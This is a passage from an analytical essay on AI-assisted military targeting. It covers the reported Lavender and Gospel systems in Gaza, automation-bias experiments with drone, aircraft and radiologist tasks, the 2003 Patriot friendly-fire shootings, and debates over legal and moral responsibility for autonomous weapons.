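| Approves 99% of correct and 97% of false flags | 17,820 | 9,506 | 65% |

The less careful reviewer stops 294 of the 9,800 mistakes, yet a person has approved every strike.

These rates must come from people whom the software has already flagged, who are harder to judge than people in general. The software flags some civilians by mistake because their records resemble those of fighters. A reviewer who would clear an ordinary shopkeeper at a glance may approve the repairman as a target, because she is reading the same call records that led the software to flag him. She needs evidence that the score is not based on, such as a report from an informant who knows the shop. The same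 calls can also provide new evidence. If the software only counted them, listening to one might clear him.

How often a reviewer agrees with the machine is a poor measure of whether the review works. The less careful reviewer agrees with 98% of the flags and the better one with 69%, so an army that treated agreement as a sign of reliability would promote the less careful officer.

### Lavender and Gospel

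The most detailed public account of such a pipeline is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Meyer (2024) summarises their account in a Fortune newsletter, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, but could not verify it. The software learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and at one point its list of potential targets had as many as 37,000 names. The training data included some civil defence workers, which might have led the software to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of militancy.

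The extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reports that, early in the war, officers did not have to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

If one name in ten were wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 wrong names. One officer could review the list in about 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds a name, but would need about 770 shifts at ten minutes a name. Checking that the target is male adds very little, because software trained on known operatives would probably flag mostly men. If a tenth of the 3,700 were women, the check would remove 370 names and raise the share of correct ones from 90% to about 91%.

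Officers reportedly relied on automated systems for more than a target's identity. Meyer describes some that signalled when a target had arrived home and some that estimated, often wrongly, how many other people were in the building. The army reportedly accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative and routinely used unguided bombs. If this account is right, an officer could identify a man correctly and still approve an unlawful strike because the estimate of how many others were there was wrong. Software that sends an alert when a man reaches home also steers officers towards attacking him there rather than somewhere away from his family.

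A second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings and other structures. Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an army statement that describes the goal as "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. A match is good evidence if the analyst identified the target before seeing the recommendation, but much weaker if she saw it first.

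The army disputes most of the reporting on Lavender. In a response quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is a terrorist. IDF (2024), the army's explanation of the two tools, presents them as technology that supports intelligence analysts. According to Schrader's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (2024), spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender after The Guardian reported on it. NZ Herald reports that an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the army's data-processing systems.

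The army acknowledges that both tools exist and that Gospel helps it produce targets quickly, but the list of 37,000, the error rate and the 20-second reviews rest on anonymous testimony. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. But RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. Much of the dispute is in effect about the reviewers' likelihood ratio. Reviewers could have caught most of the false flags if they gathered their own evidence, but very few if they looked for 20 seconds.

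Meyer puts the death toll at almost 15,000 Palestinians in the first six weeks, mainly women and children. We can't tell from that figure how much the software contributed, because the choice of bombs and the number of civilian deaths that commanders accepted would have mattered a great deal with or without it. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, the cause was the rules people had set and not malfunctioning machines. He has a point, since people choose the threshold, the time for review and the permitted harm, but the officer who approves a strike may have chosen none of them and may not even know what the threshold is.

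### American targeting in the Iran war

Much less is public about any American use of AI to find targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Software could have done anything from sorting drone video to proposing targets for approval. If it proposed targets, it is unclear how many it proposed, how many of them were rejected, or what officers saw before deciding. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what Congress should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

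The Cove treats the tempo of American operations in Venezuela and Iran as a sign of what Australian commanders should prepare for, but its ninety-second decision is a hypothetical scenario, not a measurement of American practice. Outsiders cannot place the American reviewers in the table above without knowing the number of nominations, the share rejected and the evidence behind each approval. If an officer approved a mistaken strike, the software could still be at fault, but the mistake alone would not prove it, because human analysts also pass on outdated information.

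### Why the UN description leaves out software that nominates targets

Paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report covers only systems that can engage a target without a human operator intervening, so it leaves out software that only names targets for a person to review. Researchers at SIPRI noted the same gap in an earlier draft and gave Israel's reported use of such tools in Gaza as an example. The reviewer's presence can therefore put a system outside the paragraph's description, even if she approves 97% of false flags and makes almost no difference to who dies.

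Delegations had practical reasons not to include decision-support systems. SIPRI's researchers warn that doing so could reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is and force the group to start over. It would also be hard to decide which software to cover, because software that ranks targets has a lot in common with software that sorts video or plots radar contacts, which hardly anyone wants to restrict. Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate make little sense for a database. In any case, the commander who approves a strike must comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

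The boundary between software that finds targets and an autonomous weapon is also blurry, because the software can be one part of a networked weapon. An analytical engine of the kind Sari describes in EJIL: Talk! may be part of an autonomous weapon if it sends a target to a launcher that can fire by itself, but probably is not if it sends the same target to an officer's screen and the launcher cannot fire without her.

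National legal reviews could cover some of what the UN text leaves out. The Cove proposes that Australia repeat its review of decision-support software whenever developers update, retrain or replace the underlying model. This makes sense because a new model can change who is on the list without visibly changing the screen.

### Whether the tools give people more information and time

The Israeli army told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate by helping analysts compile information more effectively, the NZ Herald reports. This is plausible for some strikes. In Uruzgan, for example, software could have put the analysts' warning about children at the top of the ground force's screen.

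The arithmetic also partly supports the defence. In the running example, a person picked at random has a 2% chance of being a combatant, and a flag raises that to 65%. The flag's likelihood ratio is 90, compared with 4.75 for the better reviewer. No army picks targets at random, so the flag should be compared with the shorter list that analysts would have made by themselves. Even so, a reviewer who has both the flag and good evidence of her own can judge a target much better than one who has only the evidence.

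Whether targeting software gives the person who approves targets more time for each one depends on how the army uses the hours the software saves. Suppose ten analysts each work eight hours a day, and each target takes three hours to find and one hour to check. They can handle 20 targets a day. If software makes finding targets almost instant, the army could keep to 20 a day and check each for four hours. It could also check 80 targets for an hour each, or 800 for six minutes each.

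The evidence suggests Israel mostly chose volume over accuracy. RUSI judges that the army's use of AI in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy, and Sylvia concludes that it was meant to expand and speed up targeting rather than refine it. Both acknowledge that the army has not opened its systems to outsiders. One of Abraham's sources said that "once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy". RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more accurate, but that would depend on having enough analysts to check each output.

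### Remedies

The most direct way to make an approval some check on the system is to give the approver independent evidence. The Cove proposes a script for legal officers in which the first question is whether the target is lawful based on the evidence the unit holds apart from the AI. An army could go further and require analysts to record their own identification of a target before they see the software's score.

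A second approver adds little if both approvers read the same screen. Two reviewers who each let through 97% of false flags would raise the share of correct approvals from 65% to about 66%, even if their decisions were unrelated. Two of the better reviewers with separate evidence would raise it to almost 98%. Evidence from outside the software therefore matters more than the number of approvers. But that evidence takes time to collect, and it isn't always independent, since a drone crew sent to look at "a fighter's house" may see what it expects to see.

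The Cove's other proposals would have the operator read out the model, its confidence and the source of its data, flag suspect data, bring in a second authority for riskier strikes, and keep records for later review. These all cover recommendations that reach the commander. Someone also has to audit the rejected candidates to find out which options she never saw.

An audit of strike plans could be fairly simple. For one target in fifty, planners could work out the options without the software and compare their best plan with the best one on the screen. The average gap would be a rough estimate of the loss from filtering. If waiting repeatedly turned out to be the best plan, the army would know to add it to the options the software shows.

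Auditing the people the software did not flag is harder. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain about two combatants, so auditors would learn more from cases just below the threshold. They should also follow up the flags that reviewers refused, because nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without them. All of this requires the army to keep data it would normally discard and to establish who people were, which armies have often failed to do even for those they killed.

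The third remedy is to limit volume. If ten officers work eight hours each and every target must get at least ten minutes, they can review at most 480 a day. A cap would be dangerous for a ship under missile attack, but a planned strike on a man asleep at home can usually wait. The delay would let some real fighters escape. Officers could also leave each file open for ten minutes and approve it anyway, so the army would still have to measure how many wrongly flagged targets they catch. But a cap helps even if officers review badly, because fewer people will die before someone notices a software error, such as mistaking every phone repairer in the city for a fighter.

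## How well people check a machine's recommendations

An approval protects people only if the approver notices when the machine is wrong. The two reviewers in the earlier example let through 20% and 97% of false flags, but those rates were made up. Experiments and accidents give some idea of how well real people catch such errors.

### Trust, over-trust and under-trust

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of mistake. An operator who approves a strike on an ambulance because the software labelled it an army truck makes an error of commission. If a family walks into the target area and he fails to notice because the software raised no alarm, he makes an error of omission. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.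 In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*

An operator can reasonably follow a machine's recommendation that turns out to be wrong. Suppose she sorts aircraft into friendly and enemy. She is right 80% of the time, the software is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the software is right in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.2), and only she is right in 4% (0.05 × 0.8), so when they disagree, the software is right about 83% of the time. If she has no time to look further, she should follow the software, even though this will occasionally lead her to the wrong answer. Her trust becomes automation bias if she defers more than the software's record justifies, or skips a check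 she could have made.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people play drone operators after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though the researchers had not told participants this. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

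In the laboratory version of the experiment, 135 people reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot's was different. In the online version, 423 people did so in 67.3% of those cases. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Whether the robot's identification differed did not depend on whether the person was right, so people who ignored it would have kept roughly their original accuracy.

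The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed 67.9% of the decisions that a talking humanoid disputed, and 65.1% of those disputed by a plain machine that answered in a text box, which is closer to military software. People who changed their answer had been less sure of it than people who kept theirs (49% against 66% confident, in the laboratory). Participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they seem to have taken the task seriously.

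It is less clear that the participants were being unreasonable. The robot had said that it could be wrong, but they did not learn how often it was, and they could not look at the marked picture again. People who are partly guessing have some reason to defer to a machine that says it was programmed to process images. The experiment shows how readily uncertain people hand over a grave decision, but not whether they would ignore contrary evidence in front of them. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

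### Friend or foe in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task that people could check for themselves, at least in the easier rounds. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

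People with the least background in AI switched their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% for people with a middling background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. Some switches were improvements, because the advice was often right, so the rates measure reliance on AI rather than bias. The 16% figure is also less certain, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

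In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. Out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

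The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often for one with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched about as often for either.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training was the cause. The cadets knew more about AI, and they took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in the untimed practice rounds, while the civilians got 52%, little better than chance. The statistical adjustment should account for some of these differences, and the gap remained after it.

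The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful. According to the paper, it covers only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But the paper counted 1,592 such rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people with five easier rounds each, about 45% of them with AI advice, gives roughly 1,580). So the 45% probably includes many rounds in which people agreed with the correct advice from the start.

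### Doctors

Experienced professionals can do much worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
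|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers knew how to interpret the images and had them on the screen, so their errors are much closer to automation bias in the strict sense than guesses about a vanished symbol are. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

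Studies of language models have found that physicians can rely on them too much or too little. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model made little difference. Physicians with access scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it, although the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. Those with access may have distrusted the model or not known how to ask it for help.

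Outside the laboratory, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not, and found no sign that the first group had copied the chatbot's assessments. People may also resist a machine more on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, several participants said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none reported following its advice blindly. These self-reports are weak evidence about behaviour, since people who defer to a machine may not notice it.

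### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot air defence battery fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

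Nearly every check had failed before that minute began. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit didn't show. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a second, simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace picture. The investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

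After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before a Patriot could fire. That safeguard was in place on 2 April, when a Patriot shot down the American F/A-18 that its software had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who studied both incidents, explains in *Patriot Wars* how the safeguard failed. Radar interference had produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the interceptor homed in on the jet.

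The official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. In that account, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Matching reports from all three made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

The inquiries also disagreed about blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to its faulty transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification equipment, poor data sharing and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better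 than the war in Iraq. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles there, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Army built automation bias into its organisation through a default automatic mode, rote drills and confidence left over from the 1991 Gulf War. That seems right to me. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules and had very little contrary evidence to ignore. Trusting the system was not foolish in general either, since none of the nine enemy missiles caused any damage or deaths.

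New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) suggests the downing of three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026 as a possible parallel. But reports conflicted on whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot them down, so the incident is not yet evidence about automation.

### Rare errors, little time and many targets

People check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has checked 500 recommendations without finding an error has little reason to check the next one carefully. An American general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer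 was roughly that they can't, and that armies should not expect them to.

More accurate software can be safer overall even if it makes its operators complacent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system is wrong in 10% of its recommendations and its operators catch 70% of the errors, leaving 3 uncaught errors per 100 recommendations. A second system is wrong in 1%, but its complacent operators catch only 20% of the errors, leaving 0.8. The army should prefer the second system, but the operators now catch only 0.2 errors per 100 recommendations instead of 7. They are hardly a safeguard, and an army that relies on them as one will be badly unprepared if the software starts failing in new conditions.

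Time pressure reduces the chance to look for other evidence. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds they had less time and the aircraft was more hidden, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A Patriot crew with one minute can query the aircraft and perhaps call headquarters, but it can't wait for a second radar. Doctors also defer more when a recommendation is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Kahn and colleagues write that American commanders in the 2026 war with Iran reportedly received information for their decisions in minutes instead of hours or days. That leaves more time for checking only if they don't attack more targets.

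High volume makes both problems worse, because the operator has less time for each target and sees a longer run of recommendations that appear correct. Holbrook's participants never learned whether they had been right, and people who approve air strikes often don't either, because few armies investigate on the ground. An operator could therefore approve many wrong targets and still believe that the software had never made a mistake.

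### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Participants in Holbrook's experiments decided before they saw the machine's advice, a commonly proposed safeguard, and still gave way in most disagreements. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that force people to think reduced over-trust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Recording the first answer also lets an army count how often its officers abandon a correct judgement because of the machine.

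Warnings about uncertainty have had mixed results. Holbrook's robot told people that it could make mistakes, but this had little effect. Across Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, describing the AI as well tested rather than still in testing changed the rate of switching by only 1.7 percentage points, although it affected the cadets much more. Both studies used general descriptions. A confidence score for each case might work better, but neither study gave people one. Explanations do not reliably help either, since the medical evidence in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

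Since 2003, the Army has trained Patriot crews on incidents like the two shootings and taught them how to question the system's classifications. Hawley approves, but says training is still too short and that operators in tests still make the same kinds of mistakes when events depart from the script. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, likewise found in three successive rounds of tests that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. Crews also need to keep the skills that the machine has taken over. The Army admitted in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the sky. Occasionally switching the software off may not be enough to restore independent judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial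 intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. The F/A-18 case is a warning that adding reviewers may not help unless they have different information. According to the official account, three sets of operators made one another more certain.

A much cruder measure certainly stopped the shootings. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. According to Hawley, the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to fire.

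### From the laboratory to a trained crew

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that identifying aircraft is a fairly junior job and that there was no reason to think the people who do it would differ from the public. Their later study undermines this argument, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Real crews also know their equipment, answer for their mistakes and can sometimes ask a colleague. Most of Holbrook's participants would presumably have behaved differently after working for a month with a robot that was wrong half the time.

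On the other hand, the cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, while the radiologists were professionals doing a version of their own job. The Patriot crews were also fully trained, but part of their training was to trust the system.

Short experiments might understate the problem. Participants have little time to become bored or complacent in ten or twelve rounds, and they aren't tired, frightened or under orders to go faster. A better test would give serving crews several weeks of correct recommendations in a simulator, then insert a wrong one and record who notices. An army could run that test on its own operators before relying on their approval, and repeat it every time the software changes.

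## Responsibility and dignity when no person decides to kill

A hypothetical drone that never misidentifies a target patrols a front line for a day and kills forty enemy soldiers. It spares every civilian and any soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and it holds its fire whenever the harm to bystanders would be excessive. All forty deaths are lawful, and an ordinary unit would have made mistakes. But nobody on the drone's side knew which soldiers it would kill, or decided to kill any of them in particular.

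Nobody can build this drone today, but it is a useful test because it removes every objection about accuracy. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) separates the question of whether machines can target properly from whether they should. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, thought they should not, even if they could save many lives.

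Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, takes the opposite view in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that using machines in battle will be ethical once they follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. The objection he finds most persuasive is that replacing soldiers with machines would make it easier for democracies to go to war, but he points out that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

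### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that nobody could answer for such a machine's killings. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that killing them would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try here. His argument runs as follows:

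1. A just war requires that someone can answer for each death in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what the machine did.
3. The commander who sent it cannot fairly answer for it either.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. If nobody will take responsibility for killing a man, he writes, the killers treat him like vermin. The man's family is also entitled to know who killed him and why. Without someone to hold responsible, courts could not prosecute war crimes, and wars would be worse as a result.

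The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people. It also learns from experience, so it may do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander's orders influence what the aircraft does but don't determine it, so punishing her may mean punishing her for somebody else's decision. He thinks the machine could be punished only if it could really suffer, in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. An army that used such a machine would still be putting soldiers in danger, because the machine would count as a soldier.

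The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that designers should make military robots respond properly to blame. That might stop a robot from repeating its mistakes, but on Sparrow's account a robot that merely corrects itself after a reprimand has not been punished.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests, because it is about machines that form their own beliefs and goals. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were like artillery, whose commanders take responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. The radar-hunting Harpy would also be like artillery by this standard. But his worry extends to some weapons with a human in the loop. He asks whether a pilot who fires because software has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile is really responsible for the death.

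### Three replies

One reply is that commanders already answer for things they can't fully predict. Sparrow supports his argument with the example of child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same example against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and few people would hesitate to hold Kony responsible for the killings that followed. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive off alone in a car is to blame if the learner crashes. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, also argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by these weapons.

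It is fair to blame the commander for taking a risk if she knew that the aircraft sometimes attacked men who had surrendered and sent it anyway, because that decision was fully under her control. If nobody could have known, blaming her would be unfair. The tracing condition, which requires someone who understands the weapon and accepts the blame, is a way of avoiding that situation. But taking a risk is usually a lesser wrong than murder, so the families of the dead might see an officer disciplined for carelessness where a pilot who killed the same men would have gone to prison for life.

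Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance, as societies do for bridges. A public authority decides how strong the bridge must be, an engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses under a 7-ton truck when the limit was 5 tons, the driver is to blame. If there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. Simpson and Müller propose the same division for autonomous weapons. Governments would set the required reliability, which Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Heyns warns that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is, so this division works only if each person's duty is clear.

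The remaining reply is that some deaths are nobody's fault. If a flood that comes once in 300 years sweeps a bridge away, the engineer did nothing wrong by not preparing for it. Simpson and Müller conclude that an army might be justified in using a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, and that nobody would be to blame for those civilians' deaths if everyone had met the required standard. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He might add that an error rate the army approved beforehand is not much like a rare flood.

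Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The weapons must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They also consider whether it is fair for one side's soldiers to escape danger while the other side's civilians still face some. The table shows a simplified version of their example, in which 20 million people face a risk of death.

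| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect most people at others' expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and reduce it for the rest | None for 10 million, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

The middle policy saves 29 lives, but a million people face five times their original risk so that others can be safer. Under the last policy nobody is worse off, though some people gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons would resemble the last policy if they met the two conditions. That seems right, provided the risk to civilians includes the extra attacks an army with such weapons might make. If each attack were safer but the army made many more, the weapons could resemble the middle policy instead.

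It would also be hard to tell whether a weapon was meeting its standard. Simpson and Müller compare it to an anti-malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. Someone has to count all the patients to know whether the drug is within that limit. Similarly, one farmer's death doesn't show whether a drone is within its limit. Armies often fail to establish whom they have killed, so the farmer's family might have to take the army's word that his death fell within an acceptable rate.

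### What the law says

A war crime normally requires a guilty mind as well as a wrongful act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who sends a drone to kill villagers is guilty whatever software it uses, but he has usually committed no crime if he had good reason to trust the drone, sent it to attack soldiers, and it hit villagers instead.

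Responsibility is harder to settle when an officer recklessly launches a drone, knowing that it often mistakes villagers for soldiers. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Many lawyers read the Rome Statute as requiring more than recklessness, so the International Criminal Court might acquit an officer whom the tribunal could have convicted.

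When a commander orders many attacks, knowing that civilians will die is harder to separate from accepting a risk that they will. If each of 500 attacks carries an independent 1% risk of hitting civilians by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is more than 99%. The commander can be almost certain that civilians will die without knowing which attack will kill them. But this is equally true of a general who orders 500 air strikes by human crews, and courts don't treat that alone as a crime.

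Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that this doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons. A machine has no guilty mind, so it commits no crime for which its commander could be liable, and she cannot punish it. Human Rights Watch accepted that someone who deliberately used the weapon to commit a crime would be guilty. It also expected most lawsuits for compensation to fail, because the law often protects armed forces and their contractors from being sued.

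Heller calls the problem of accountability gaps "significantly overstated" and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. The table compares the two in broad terms.

| What happened | A soldier fired | An autonomous weapon fired |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable mistake | Usually no crime | Usually no crime |
| Someone planned to kill civilians | The planner and the soldier are guilty | The planner is guilty |
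| Someone knowingly took a serious risk with civilians' lives | Depends on the court | Depends on the court |
| The attacker chose to kill prisoners without orders | The soldier is guilty, and perhaps the commander | Perhaps nobody |

Heller is right about most of these cases. People who kill by mistake often face no charge now. After the Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado in 2003, US Central Command found no negligence. The exception is Sparrow's surrendering column, in the last row. Present weapons would hardly ever belong in that row, because a drone that matches images to a target profile would kill prisoners by failing to recognise that they had surrendered, not by choosing to murder them. That failure is either a reasonable mistake or a risk that somebody took. The gap would become much more serious if armies used machines that set their own goals.

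State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty person. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. It cannot blame the software, because its own forces launched the weapon. But a reasonable mistake may not violate the law, and then the victim's family may have no right to compensation. Heyns counts accountability as part of the right to life and says it has traditionally been a strictly human matter. He cites the Nuremberg tribunal's view that crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that the law can be enforced only by punishing the individuals who commit them.

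### Why lawful killing might still violate dignity

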